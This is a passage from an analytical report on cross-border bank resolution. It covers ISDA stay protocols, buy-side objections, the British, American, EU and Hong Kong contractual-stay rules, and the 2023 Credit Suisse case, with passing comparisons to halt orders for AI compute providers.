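Suppose a German bank and an American bank have an interest-rate swap under an English-law Master Agreement. The swap is worth €20 million to the American bank, and neither side holds collateral. At 8pm Frankfurt time on a Friday, the German authority puts the German bank into resolution and announces a stay. Stays under the EU's 2014 directive can last until midnight at the end of the next business day, which here is Monday, 76 hours after the announcement.

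The table applies to a failure that happens today, after Brexit, where the Bank of England has not recognised the German action and the contract has no other clause accepting the stay.

| Frankfurt time | Hours elapsed | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 8pm | 0 | English law still allows the American bank to terminate. | The American bank has to wait. |
| Saturday and Sunday | 4 to 52 | The American bank prepares to terminate, and the authority cannot promise a buyer that the swap will survive. | The authority can negotiate a sale or prepare a bail-in with the swap in place. |
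| Monday, 9am | 61 | The American bank ends the swap, claims €20 million and looks for a replacement. | The swap continues. |
| Monday, midnight | 76 | The stay ends in Germany, too late for this swap. | The stay ends. If the resolution has succeeded, the American bank cannot terminate because of the failure. If not, it can. |

The protocol gives the authority a weekend and a full trading day. Waiting can cost the American bank money. If the swap's value rises to €22 million on Monday and the resolution fails, the bank's claim on the failed company is €2 million larger than it would have been that morning.

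These stays are commonly described as "48-hour" stays, but that is only approximate because their length depends on when they start. If the German authority announced its decision at 1am on Monday, the stay would last 47 hours, until midnight at the end of Tuesday, the next business day. JD Supra's *Orderly Unwinding* likewise describes the British stay as ending at midnight on the business day after the suspension begins.

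The Bank of England could produce the same result by recognising the German action on Friday evening, but the protocol does not require a decision in London that night.

### How regulators persuaded the banks

On 5 November 2013 the FDIC, the Bank of England, Germany's BaFin and Switzerland's FINMA announced a joint letter asking ISDA to change its standard contracts. The four authorities supported a short suspension of termination rights when a large international firm entered resolution (FDIC, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Bank of England, German Federal Financial Supervisory Authority*, 2013). ISDA's later account also lists Japan's authorities among those that made the request.

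ISDA replied the next day that it had spent the year discussing the problem with policymakers and the market and had explored several ways to suspend termination rights (ISDA, 2013). One was to change the contracts, which key regulators supported. ISDA consistently argued that legislation would be better, but accepted a contractual solution until legislation arrived.

In October 2014, 18 large banks agreed to sign:

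- **United States:** Bank of America Merrill Lynch, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan Chase and Morgan Stanley
- **Japan:** Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho, Nomura and Sumitomo Mitsui
- **United Kingdom:** Barclays, HSBC and Royal Bank of Scotland
- **France:** BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole and Société Générale
- **Switzerland:** Credit Suisse and UBS
- **Germany:** Deutsche Bank

ISDA (2014) announced on 12 November that the protocol was open and that all 18 had signed. The protocol took effect less than 14 months after the authorities' letter.

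Signing was voluntary, but the banks had good reason to agree because the request came from authorities with power over them. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC had also told certain large firms to address cross-default rights in their required resolution plans. A bank that refused to sign would have had to find another solution and explain it to the same officials.

The protocol was also reciprocal, with each of the 18 banks giving up the same rights against the others. All 18 had their headquarters in the six countries whose regimes qualified by name, so every bank that accepted foreign stays got the same protection for its home authority's stay.

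The banks still worried that the rest of the market would stay out. Regulators promised to develop rules in 2015 that would bring in other firms, and the protocol contained a sunset clause in case they did not. Other signatories could stop accepting one of the six named regimes for a bank if, by 1 January 2018, the bank was not subject to rules restricting its counterparties' termination rights under that regime. For later regimes, the deadline was that date or 18 months after the regime took effect, whichever was later. The banks' consent therefore gave regulators about three years to impose similar terms on everyone else.

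### How many firms signed

ISDA estimated that the 18 banks' signatures would extend stays to more than 90 percent of those banks' outstanding derivatives by notional amount, the sum on which the parties base their payments. That figure is a share of the banks' own trades, whereas The Trade's 2014 news report *Buy-siders up in arms over new ISDA derivatives protocol* attributed 90 percent of global derivative trades to the 18 banks. Because notional amounts give the most weight to the largest trades, the rest could involve a great many smaller counterparties.

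The law firm Friedman Kaplan argued in October 2014 that the protocol would do much less to reduce systemic risk than its supporters claimed. It noted that the protocol left out every bank that had not signed, as well as hedge funds, asset managers, pension funds and insurers, and that the suspension was very short.

The 2015 version extended coverage to securities financing, in which firms lend securities or borrow cash against them. Mizrahi (2015), in *Over Twenty "Global Systemically Important Banks" Sign ISDA Protocol*, reports a Financial Stability Board estimate that this brought more than $560 billion of cross-border business under the protocol. According to ISDA, 21 financial groups signed the new version at its launch in November.

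ISDA's latest available count, dated 6 November 2024, is 400 adhering parties. This figure includes separate subsidiaries of the same group, while the earlier figure of 21 counts banking groups, so the two figures do not show how much participation grew.

### Why fund managers refused

The buy side consists of firms that use derivatives to invest or manage risk rather than deal in them, such as pension funds, insurers, hedge funds and asset managers. Their reaction to the protocol in 2014 was hostile. One buy-side lawyer called it "absurd" and "insane", according to *Buy side attacks Isda early termination protocol*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net.

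Fund managers objected mainly on legal grounds. They have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' interests, and the right to end contracts with a failed bank immediately may save a client money. A manager who gave up that right to make the financial system safer would be risking the client's money for everyone's benefit. Richard Metcalfe of the Investment Management Association told The Trade that investors gained no individual benefit from accepting the stay, and that signing might also breach other rules, such as the EU's rules for retail investment funds.

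ISDA accepted the fund managers' fiduciary argument. Its *Resolution Protocol*, a November 2014 reply to press coverage, described their position and added, "And they're right." ISDA had made the same point to regulators, who agreed to separate the funds from the banks, so only banks signed in 2014.

The banks' bargain did not work for funds because it was not reciprocal for them. A pension fund will not enter bank resolution, so it would give up rights and gain nothing from the banks' promise to respect a stay. Most customers of a compute provider would be in a similar position if governments asked them to accept foreign AI halt orders. They would agree to lose a service in an emergency and receive no matching promise.

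Funds also doubted that stays would calm a crisis, because funds that would lose the right to leave once resolution began might leave earlier. Managers told The Trade that if they had to sign, they would look to close their positions before a stay could begin. This concern is serious because a stay has no effect until the authority acts. Before then, a fund worried about a bank can stop making new trades with it and try to move existing ones to a competitor. But a fund without a stay also has reason to leave a weak bank early, so the protocol's extra effect is hard to judge.

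People objected to the length of the stay for opposite reasons. One fund participant said that 48 hours could be a long time if the market moved the wrong way. Abigail Bell, a partner at the law firm Dechert, thought it was a very short time for a regulator to check and transfer a failing bank's contracts. A stay can be both long enough to cost a fund money and too short to save the bank. Bell also expected some firms to take their business to banks that had not signed the protocol.

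Some objections concerned who should decide whether to suspend rights. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, buy-side associations argued that if the Financial Stability Board wanted to suspend rights under the US Bankruptcy Code, it should ask Congress to amend the Code. Adam Jacobs of the Alternative Investment Management Association, which represents hedge funds, made a similar point about Europe. A contract drafted at regulators' request can have much the same effect as a law without legislators debating it first.

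ISDA said that buy-side representatives had joined the working group from the start and received every draft, but two of the hedge funds' trade associations said they had not been properly consulted. Inviting trade bodies to comment on drafts could not answer the fiduciary objection anyway, because it applied whatever the drafts contained.

### The 2016 and 2018 protocols

ISDA responded by letting funds accept only what regulation required. On 3 May 2016, it published the Resolution Stay Jurisdictional Modular Protocol, which has a separate module for each country's rules. A fund first chooses a module, then decides whether to amend its contracts with all the regulated firms that have signed that module, only those belonging to G-SIBs, or only firms that it names (ISDA, 2016).

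Suppose a pension fund trades with four British banks, and British rules require those banks to obtain its consent to stays. The fund can sign the British module and name those four banks, which leaves its contracts with Japanese banks unchanged. Under the 2015 protocol, it would have accepted stays under every qualifying regime in its contracts with every other signatory, even where no rule required this.

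Regulators had opposed letting funds choose their counterparties, according to Risk.net's *Flexibility a sticking point in buy-side resolution stay protocol*, but the funds got that choice. Risk.net's *Flexibility of new stay protocol seen as draw for buy side* reports that lawyers thought the new protocol gave fund managers enough flexibility to accept the loss of termination rights.

The choice of banks probably mattered less than the rules behind it. Once a regulator forbids a bank to trade without the clause, a manager who gives up a client's right gets something in return, which is continued access to the largest dealers. The manager can reasonably decide that this access is worth accepting a short stay, and that signing is therefore in the client's interest.

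The United States got a separate protocol on 31 July 2018. It amends only contracts in which at least one party is subject to the US stay rules, so an agreement between two pension funds is unaffected. According to ISDA (2018), a manager can sign for all its clients, for those it names, or for everyone except those it excludes. The amendments took effect in stages:

| Other party to the contract | Date |
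|---|---|
| Another firm subject to the US rules | 1 January 2019 |
| Most other financial firms | 1 July 2019 |
| Small financial institutions and everyone else | 1 January 2020 |

The US protocol keeps the two-part structure of the 2015 version. Signatories accept stays under US resolution law and under the regimes of France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They also accept limits on cross-default rights when an affiliate enters ordinary insolvency. These limits do not stop a fund from terminating if the bank it trades with becomes insolvent or fails to pay, according to an ISDA FAQ (2018). The US protocol also covers more kinds of contracts than the 2014 version, including agreements to buy, sell or lend securities.

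*Buy-siders eye ways to get ahead of US resolution stay rules*, published on Risk.net shortly before the July 2019 date, notes that asset managers had earlier threatened to abandon their contracts at the first sign of trouble.

### No use in a bank failure

No authority appears to have relied on a protocol to stop foreign counterparties from terminating their contracts during a bank failure, and no court appears to have ruled on one. Among the original 18 signatories, Credit Suisse came closest to being a test case, but the Swiss authorities did not put it into resolution in 2023.

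The legal risk in Section 1 is probably modest, because a court would be enforcing a contract term, as with the Article 55 clause, and the firms' obligations during the stay would be limited and brief. The court might still have to decide whether a foreign authority had followed its own law, or whether a regime added later had met the safeguards.

Section 2 is harder to predict because it depends on events in a bankruptcy case. If the failed parent keeps its guarantees, the bankruptcy judge must give the counterparties' claims priority within about two days, but the protocol does not bind the judge. If the judge needs longer or refuses, and the parent has not moved its guarantees elsewhere, counterparties around the world could regain their termination rights at the same time. The group would then face the same rush to terminate that Lehman did, delayed by a few days.

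## The stay rules that made counterparties sign

Bank regulators had no direct authority over most of the firms that stayed out of the 2014 protocol. The Federal Reserve cannot order a Dutch pension fund to give up a termination right in an English-law contract, but it can forbid JPMorgan to trade with the fund until the fund does so. If the fund refuses, it needs another dealer.

Lawyers expected rules of this kind. *Derivatives update one step closer to obligatory contractual stays on termination rights* (2015), from the law firm Fieldfisher, noted that nobody expected firms outside the systemically important group to sign the protocol until regulation required it.

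The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, adopted Britain's rule in November 2015 and set it out in *Contractual stays in financial contracts governed by third-country law* (2015). A British bank may not take on a new obligation under a foreign-law financial contract, or materially amend an old one, unless the counterparty has agreed to the limits that British resolution law would impose. The duty falls only on the bank, but JD Supra's *UK banking regulator finalizes rules* pointed out that it would indirectly affect every firm that trades with British banks, including American firms.

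### Banks and contracts under the American rule

The American version, the Federal Reserve's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important U.S. Banking Organizations* (2017), came two years later and went further. It applied to the eight American G-SIBs of the time: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo. It also covers nearly all the companies they control, at home or abroad, and the American operations of foreign G-SIBs. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote matching rules for the parts of these groups they oversee.

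Control can mean holding as little as 25 percent of a company's voting shares. Banks wanted the rule to cover only companies whose accounts they consolidate with their own, because a minority shareholder may be unable to make a company rewrite its contracts. The Federal Reserve kept the broader test, which the Dodd-Frank Act also uses, but excluded several kinds of temporary investment.

The rule mainly covers derivatives, securities loans and repos (cash loans secured by securities). The first draft also covered simple currency and share trades that give neither side a right to terminate on default, and some banks said they had millions of these. The final rule excludes any contract that has no default rights and no limits on transfer, because such a contract contains nothing to stay. It also exempts contracts with clearing houses, certain investment advice agreements with retail customers,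 and existing warrants (tradable rights to buy a security), whose many holders would have had to vote on any change.

As far as the Federal Reserve's account shows, central banks and governments did not ask for an exemption from the stay rules themselves, but others asked on their behalf and noted that Britain and Germany had granted one. The Federal Reserve refused because these counterparties could also disrupt a resolution if they all terminated their contracts at once. It gave banks until 2020 to get these counterparties' consent.

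### The two required terms

Under one of the two terms, the counterparty accepts American resolution powers. If the bank enters resolution under the Dodd-Frank Act or the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which covers failed insured banks, the counterparty may terminate the contract only as far as American law would allow. It also accepts that the FDIC can transfer the contract to another company.

The Federal Reserve thought that foreign courts should enforce these statutes anyway, but it recognised that a court might refuse. A swap with a Japanese insurer therefore needs the term even if New York law governs it, while a New York-law swap with a Texas insurer does not, because the FDIC can easily enforce the statute against the Texas insurer.

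The other term bars cross-defaults when an affiliate enters resolution or bankruptcy, much as Section 2 of the 2015 protocol does. The contract also must not prohibit a failed parent from transferring its guarantee to a new company.

The bar extends to rights that are "indirectly" related to the affiliate's failure. For example, if a parent's bankruptcy causes a rating agency to downgrade its subsidiary, a fund cannot terminate its contract with the subsidiary because of the downgrade. Critics complained that "indirectly" had no clear limit, and the Federal Reserve replied that a list of forbidden reasons would be easy to evade. In a dispute, the fund must prove its right to terminate by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than courts normally apply in contract cases.

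As under the protocol, the fund can still terminate the contract if the company it trades with goes bankrupt or fails to pay. If the failed affiliate had guaranteed the contract, the fund can also regain the right to terminate after a short stay in some circumstances, such as when nobody remains responsible for the guarantee.

The first of these terms extends powers that Congress had already created, but the bar on cross-defaults also applies in ordinary bankruptcy, where no statute imposed one. Critics called it a de facto amendment to the Bankruptcy Code. The Federal Reserve answered that the Dodd-Frank Act required it to set stricter standards for the largest banks, and that counterparties kept all their rights against the bankrupt company itself. That is true, but counterparties lost rights against the company's affiliates that Congress had never voted to take away.

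### Old contracts and the safe harbour

The American rule also reaches contracts that existed before it. Suppose an Australian pension fund made 200 swaps with an American bank in 2015. All 200 come under the rule if the fund, or another company in its consolidated group, makes a single new covered trade with any covered company in the bank's group on or after 1 January 2019. Otherwise, the fund can leave the swaps unchanged until they expire. A fund that wanted to keep its old rights therefore had to give up new covered trades with the entire banking group.

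Britain was more lenient. The PRA thought it disproportionate to make banks reopen all their old contracts, although the Bank of England can order a particular bank to do so if the contracts would obstruct that bank's resolution.

Under the American rule's safe harbour, a contract complies if the parties amend it through ISDA's 2015 protocol or a later American one. Signing a protocol gives counterparties more protection than the rule does. For instance, the 2015 protocol includes a right to priority in a guarantor's bankruptcy, a right the Federal Reserve refused to add to its list of permitted creditor protections.

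In exchange, the signatory must accept the terms for every covered bank that signs, including banks that come under the rule later. Funds asked to choose which banks they signed for, as ISDA's 2016 protocol had let them do, or to sign for a fixed list of banks. The Federal Reserve rejected both requests because universal consent was its reason for allowing the extra protections. But it agreed that the American protocol could exclude contracts between firms that the rule did not cover, and could be limited to the resolution regimes of the six countries named in the 2015 version.

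### The European and Hong Kong rules

The EU's 2014 directive required banks to obtain consent to bail-ins but not to stays, as Mondaq's *BRRD contractual recognition of bail in and resolution stays* explains. Some member states acted on their own, including Germany, whose parliament passed a law in November 2015. Article 71a of the directive later created a common rule. Ireland's version, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Contractual recognition of resolution stay powers* (2020), requires banks to include a stay term in financial contracts under non-EU law from 28 December 2020.

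The European Commission then specified what the term must contain. Its rules applied from 5 September 2021, according to Ashurst's *BRRD* (2021). The EU has since extended the same duty to insurers. *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on Contractual Recognition of Resolution Stay Powers* (2026), from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, states that EIOPA must submit its standards to the Commission by 29 July 2027.

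Hong Kong's rules took effect on 27 August 2021. They apply to banks incorporated there, their Hong Kong holding companies, and affiliates whose obligations the bank or holding company guarantees. Conventus Law (2020) reports that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) proposed to cover fewer contracts and companies than its stay power reaches, to limit compliance costs.

Under the British, EU and Hong Kong rules, counterparties agree to accept stays that already exist in local resolution law. Only the American rule adds a restriction for ordinary bankruptcy.

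### Hong Kong's review of compliance

In April 2025 the HKMA published a review of how the city's largest banks had applied its rules. At the end of 2024 the banks had financial contracts with a notional value of HK$94 trillion, of which 65 percent, or about HK$61 trillion, fell under the rules. The banks had added the term to more than HK$60 trillion of those contracts, with over 5,700 counterparties.

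English law governed 94 percent of the covered contracts by value, and American law another 3 percent. A stay that worked only under Hong Kong law would therefore have missed most of the banks' derivatives. G-SIBs were the counterparties for 61 percent of the covered value, other banks for 23 percent, and nonfinancial companies for 3 percent.

The banks amended 46 percent of the covered value through ISDA's Hong Kong protocol and 54 percent through separate agreements with each counterparty. The HKMA found that banks and other financial firms were more willing to use the protocol because they had signed similar ones for other countries. But banks were the counterparties for 84 percent of the value, so a good deal of the business between banks must also have gone through separate agreements.

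Negotiations were slowest with smaller businesses, corporate and institutional clients, and financial firms from countries with no stay rules. Many needed time to understand what the banks were asking them to accept. Some banks produced podcasts and lists of common questions, or spoke directly to the clients' management. The $500 cost of joining the protocol may also have mattered to small clients.

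Hong Kong's stay rules exempt contracts from before August 2021 unless the parties renew or materially amend them. When a client started trading again under an old agreement after years without a trade, some banks did not notice in time that the agreement now needed the required term. Others avoided this by amending all their old contracts or by checking each trade before or after making it.

Record-keeping was also uneven. One bank used its parent group's system without adapting it to the Hong Kong rules, so staff had to work around it manually and some data were wrong. These errors could matter on a resolution weekend, when the authority needs to know within hours which counterparties can still terminate their contracts.

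### Six years from request to compliance

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | G20 leaders ask the FSB for proposals on obstacles to cross-border resolution. |
| November 2013 | Four countries' authorities ask ISDA to change its contracts. |
| November 2014 | Eighteen large banks sign the first protocol. |
| May 2015 | The PRA proposes the British rule. |
| November 2015 | The PRA adopts it. |
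| May 2016 | The Federal Reserve proposes the American rule. |
| June 2016 | The British rule begins to apply to trades with banks and investment firms. |
| January 2017 | The British rule applies to all other counterparties. |
| September 2017 | The Federal Reserve publishes its final rule. |
| July 2018 | ISDA publishes the American protocol. |
| January 2019 | The American rule applies to trades between covered banks. |
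| July 2019 | It applies to trades with most other financial firms. |
| January 2020 | It applies to trades with everyone else. |

The first protocol took 14 months from the G20's request. Another 18 months passed before the Federal Reserve proposed its rule, and 16 more before it published the final text. Banks and their counterparties then had almost 28 months to comply, the longest stage of the process.

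Drafting took time partly because three American agencies had to agree on matching rules. The FDIC did not propose its version until 26 October 2016, more than five months after the Federal Reserve's, according to the OCC's *Mandatory Contractual Stay Requirements for Qualified Financial Contracts*. The agencies also had to change their capital rules. A bank can usually calculate its capital needs from the net amount a counterparty owes it, provided it can terminate the contracts promptly. Without the change, firms that accepted the new terms would have needed considerably more capital.

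The protocol's sunset clause set a deadline of 1 January 2018. The Federal Reserve's rule took effect seven weeks earlier, and FDIC staff recommended that the FDIC's rule take effect on 1 January (FDIC, 2017).

The long compliance period was mainly for the counterparties. Banks told the Federal Reserve that many clients had never heard of the protocol and would need an explanation before they could sign. ISDA published the American protocol ten months after the final rule, which left less than six months before the first deadline. Britain took about 20 months from proposal to full application, but it received only 13 responses to its consultation and did not require banks to amend all their old contracts.

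### Why counterparties signed

A fund that disliked the American terms had few alternatives. It could move its swaps from Goldman Sachs to Barclays, but the PRA's rule applied there. By 2017 Germany, Switzerland and Japan also required their banks to obtain consent to stays in foreign-law contracts. Each country required counterparties to accept its own stay, so a fund that switched banks would still have had to sign a stay clause.

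These governments license the dealers and can punish them for breaking the rules. They also shared an interest, because each was home to large banks whose contracts crossed borders. If only one country had acted, its banks would have lost business to banks in the others. Governments that wanted to use access to chips and data centres in the same way would need similar cooperation among the countries where compute providers operate.

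Consent was also fairly cheap, since a fund gave up a right it might never use, usually for about two days.

The method was less useful where the bank needed the counterparty more than the reverse. The PRA first planned to exempt only certain clearing houses and payment systems. It then accepted that foreign ones were unlikely to agree to the term and that British banks might lose access to markets abroad, so it exempted all clearing houses and payment systems. In Hong Kong, contracts with clearing houses, exchanges, governments and central banks came to about HK$26 trillion, or 28 percent of the value of all the banks' financial contracts. The HKMA advises banks to negotiate with clearing houses in advance instead.

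### Objections and evidence

The Federal Reserve received about 30 comments, and several accused it of assuming the costs without measuring them. It replied that the costs would be small because the lost rights were narrow and counterparties would rarely have used them. It also argued that even a slight reduction in the risk of a financial crisis would be worth a great deal. This is plausible, but the Federal Reserve gave no figures for the costs or the benefits.

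Some commenters estimated that the protocol already covered more than 90 percent of swaps by notional value and asked why a rule was necessary. The best answer is that this coverage was incomplete without American rules and could have lapsed under the sunset clause.

Counterparties again objected to the risk of waiting, and added that ordinary users of derivatives rarely hold collateral from the bank. The Federal Reserve replied that each counterparty gains by terminating its contracts first, but if they all terminate, a solvent subsidiary can fail and they all lose. This argument justifies restricting everyone at once, but it does little for a fund that could have terminated early without harming anyone.

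The hardest objection to assess is that trading would move to dealers outside the rules. Commenters repeated the fund managers' earlier warning about leaving weak banks early, and added that managers might avoid G-SIBs even in normal times. The Federal Reserve answered that smaller dealers could pick up the lost business, so total trading need not fall, but it did not estimate how much would move. If one of those smaller dealers failed, however, the rule would not stop its counterparties from terminating their contracts immediately.

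British banks had a similar worry about their foreign subsidiaries, whose local competitors might not need to ask for consent. The PRA responded by exempting subsidiaries whose obligations no British firm guarantees or supports. It also delayed the rule, partly to let other countries catch up, and promised to review the effects on banks' business.

Hong Kong's experience is some evidence that most counterparties sign rather than leave. The HKMA describes slow negotiations, including with firms from countries that have no stay rules, but does not report that clients took their business elsewhere. However, its figures cover only contracts the banks still had at the end of 2024, so they would not include any clients who had already left.

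## Credit Suisse in 2023: recognition prepared but not used

By March 2023 Britain had its recognition statute, the largest banks had signed the stay protocols, and regulators in the main financial centres were requiring counterparties to accept stays. That month Credit Suisse, which operated in more than 50 countries, became the first G-SIB to come close to failure since governments built this system. Switzerland had a plan to resolve the bank, and authorities abroad were ready to support it, but the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS instead.

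### The run and the takeover

Credit Suisse had assets of CHF531 billion at the end of 2022. Weder di Mauro (2024), in *Still Too Big To Fail?*, blames its fall on years of losses, scandals and poor risk management. In 2021, for example, it lost $5.5 billion when one client, the investment firm Archegos, collapsed. The bank was not short of capital, as its core capital stayed above 14 percent of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for risk) in its last three quarters of independence.

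In October 2022 a false social media post led wealthy Asian clients to withdraw money from Credit Suisse. The withdrawals slowed by the end of the year, but the American bank failures of March 2023 made depositors nervous again. The bank then announced that it had found material weaknesses in its financial reporting controls. The next day its shares fell sharply after a large shareholder said it could not increase its stake. Clients withdrew CHF67 billion in the first quarter, and this time Swiss retail customers joined the run.

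Liquidity support from the Swiss National Bank kept Credit Suisse open until the weekend. Cull puts the support at CHF168 billion, the most any single bank has ever received. Weder di Mauro's figure of about CHF250 billion is probably what the authorities offered rather than what the bank borrowed. The government used emergency law to insure the central bank against losses.

The Swiss authorities had considered a bail-in, temporary nationalisation, a merger with UBS, and a bankruptcy that would protect only the essential Swiss business. On Sunday 19 March they announced the merger. UBS paid Credit Suisse's shareholders about $3 billion. The government agreed to cover up to CHF9 billion of losses on certain hard-to-value assets, after UBS had borne the first CHF5 billion. UBS gave up the guarantees that August, by which time the government had earned about CHF200 million from them.

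### The bail-in that Switzerland had planned

Under the resolution plan, FINMA, the Swiss resolution authority, would have declared Credit Suisse no longer viable on Sunday and appointed a new chairman. It would have written off the old shares and the Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, and converted about $50 billion of other bonds into new shares.

Weder di Mauro estimates that the bank would have opened on Monday with an equity ratio of about 40 percent. It had almost $100 billion of capital and loss-absorbing debt against risk-weighted assets of about $240 billion. Cancelling debt does not reduce a bank's assets, so nearly all of that $100 billion would have become equity. Few banks have ever been so well capitalised, but depositors might have kept leaving, because a shortage of capital had not caused their fear.

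### What the Bank of England had ready

Credit Suisse's British operations traded currencies, made loans and raised funding for the whole group. The British authorities had belonged to the bank's crisis management group for years and had been planning for its possible failure since the withdrawals of October 2022. A Swiss resolution would have needed recognition in Britain for three things.

| What Credit Suisse had | Effect of British recognition | Risk without it |
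|---|---|---|
| A UK branch | The Swiss resolution would have had legal force over the branch. | Creditors could have contested Swiss control of the branch's assets. |
| Three bail-in debt instruments under English law | The Swiss conversion into shares would have bound the holders. | Holders could have sued in London for full repayment. |
| Large portfolios of financial contracts under English law | English courts would have enforced the Swiss stay. | Counterparties that had not accepted Swiss stays could have terminated. |

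Recognition probably mattered most for the bonds, because many of Credit Suisse's derivatives counterparties had already agreed under ISDA's protocol and the Swiss stay rules to delay terminating their contracts, whatever the Bank of England decided.

The Bank of England planned to announce recognition at the same time as FINMA announced the resolution. In the PrivatBank case, it had announced recognition more than four years after the bail-in. It began work on Credit Suisse before there was a resolution to recognise, and discussed the case directly with FINMA and the Treasury so that it could apply the same statutory test within a weekend.

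However, Cull writes only that the Bank "was getting ready to make a recognition decision". The Treasury also had to approve the decision, and Cull does not report that it had. His article is the Bank's own account, published three years later, and no court or outside reviewer has examined the draft decision.

### Bonds in American hands

The legal problem was harder in the United States. American investors held some of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds, and US law requires a company to register any securities it offers or sells unless an exemption applies. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treat converting a bond into shares as an offer and a sale, even when a foreign authority orders the conversion and the investor has no choice. Registration requires detailed disclosures and updated accounts, and usually takes months.

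EU and British laws are less restrictive. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2024 Resolution Report*, they require no prospectus without an offer to the public, and a compulsory conversion probably does not count as one. American banks can also avoid the problem, because their parent companies would go through Chapter 11 and US securities law exempts exchanges that a bankruptcy court supervises. Foreign banks cannot use this exemption, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

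Foreign banks instead looked to the exemption in section 3(a)(9) of the Securities Act of 1933, which companies often use to exchange debt for shares. It applies when a company exchanges securities exclusively with its existing holders and pays nobody to solicit the exchange. A bail-in seems to fit if a bank's parent company gives its own shares to its bondholders, because the issuer and the investors stay the same and nobody has to be persuaded. The exemption would be harder to claim if bondholders received shares in a different company.

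In March 2023 FINMA could not be fully sure that the SEC would agree to a bail-in, although it had spent months preparing and had brought the SEC into the crisis management group. Weder di Mauro reports that the SEC would not give assurance in advance, even if the bank's American lawyers had written a favourable opinion. She describes the "chaos" that would have followed if FINMA had announced a bail-in on Sunday evening and the SEC had replied on Monday morning that it needed more time.

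### The SEC's 2026 letters

In April 2026 SEC staff told the Bank of England in a no-action letter that they would not recommend enforcement if a British bail-in went ahead without registration. The Bank had asked for the letter and said it gave "additional assurance regarding the cross-border operability of bail-in".

The relief is narrow. In a British bail-in, bondholders first receive interim certificates and later exchange them for shares. The staff accepted this extra step, apparently because holders cannot transfer the certificates. If the certificates were transferable, some shares might go to people who never owned the bonds, and section 3(a)(9) covers only existing holders. Davis Polk warns that the letter may not help countries where the certificates can be traded.

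On the day the staff published the letter, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told them to prepare a general exemption for foreign bail-ins. UBS obtained its own letter on 8 July. It covers a conversion of UBS Group's bail-in debt ordered by FINMA, according to freewritings.law's *SEC No-Action Letter on Bail-In Securities* (2026). PYMNTS's *SEC Clears Path for UBS Crisis Resolution Plans* (2026) reports that the staff still regarded the conversion as an offer and sale but accepted that an exemption could apply.

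In a no-action letter, the SEC's staff tells a company what it will do. The letter does not change the statute or bind a judge, so an investor who lost money in a bail-in could still argue in court that the bank should have registered the shares. A formal exemption would be safer. Even the letters came more than three years after the Credit Suisse weekend, although they needed no legislation or agreement with another government.

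### The FSB's work on carrying out bail-ins

The FSB had begun working on the same problems in 2023, when it held a workshop on how countries recognise a foreign bail-in. Cull also mentions a round table at which officials and lawyers worked through a hypothetical case under the laws of five jurisdictions. In 2024 the FSB brought in securities regulators, who compared the rules of the EU, Britain and the United States and concluded that section 3(a)(9) was the most plausible existing American exemption.

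In 2025 the FSB set up a task force on bail-in execution, led by Jenny Traille of the FDIC. It brings together resolution authorities and market regulators, and covers securities law, recognition and the practical steps of a conversion. The task force is continuing in 2026, but the FSB planned no major changes to its standards that year because it thought recent events pointed to "execution gaps rather than policy gaps".

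That diagnosis fits the American problem fairly well. The Key Attributes already called for fast recognition, and even with new wording from the FSB, FINMA would not have known what the SEC would do on Monday morning. The task force cannot grant an exemption, but it can help officials find such conflicts early. Each national regulator then has to resolve its own.

In September 2026 the head of the EU's Single Resolution Board said that regulators were better prepared for another Credit Suisse (Bautzer 2026, *Regulators better prepared for next Credit Suisse, says SRB head*). He also leads the FSB's steering group on resolution, so he was partly judging his own work.

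### Was the plan usable?

A group of experts appointed by the Swiss government found that members of the crisis management group, who had worked on the resolution plan, were confident they could have carried out the bail-in. The FSB's review of the 2023 failures, which Weder di Mauro quotes, "did not identify any material remaining obstacles to resolution".

Many commentators disagreed and, in her words, "spoke of incalculable risks to financial stability". Some of them had misunderstood the plan, although the critics also had better arguments. Saving the Swiss business and liquidating everything else was the last resort if a bail-in failed, but many people in Switzerland believed that this was what resolution meant.

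One concern was the risk to other banks. The bail-in would have imposed losses on about $70 billion of investments, more than any earlier bail-in. The write-off of the AT1 bonds alone, less than a quarter of that amount, disrupted the European market for such bonds. By the following Friday, investors were worried about Deutsche Bank, and the German chancellor felt obliged to defend it in public. But many market participants thought that Credit Suisse's troubles were specific to it and that the damage from a bail-in would have been contained.

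Switzerland also lacked a public guarantee for emergency lending, which its politicians had discussed for years without enacting. This was a weakness in its preparations, but it does not explain the choice of a merger, because the merger needed the same emergency law.

The American securities problem is the strongest evidence against the FSB's confident verdict. Davis Polk notes that the FSB's own review recorded a warning from SEC staff about possible legal challenges to a foreign bail-in. This obstacle could delay the conversion of billions of dollars of bonds, so it seems material even if officials expected to overcome it.

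Weder di Mauro takes a position between the two sides. She thinks the authorities were right to choose the merger because it was less risky, and that nobody can know whether a bail-in would have worked. The two sides were also partly answering different questions, since officials could have been right that they were able to carry out the plan and ministers right to avoid it when a buyer was available.

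### The AT1 bonds

As part of the merger, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, worth about $17 billion. Bondholders normally rank ahead of shareholders, but here the shareholders received about $3 billion and the AT1 holders received nothing.

The write-off resembled a bail-in, but FINMA had not put Credit Suisse into resolution. It relied instead on a clause in the bonds that permitted a full write-down if the bank received public support. The recognition laws and clauses that authorities had prepared for a Swiss resolution therefore did not apply. The write-off surprised European regulators, since AT1 bonds in their countries generally absorb losses this way only in a resolution, after shareholders have lost everything.

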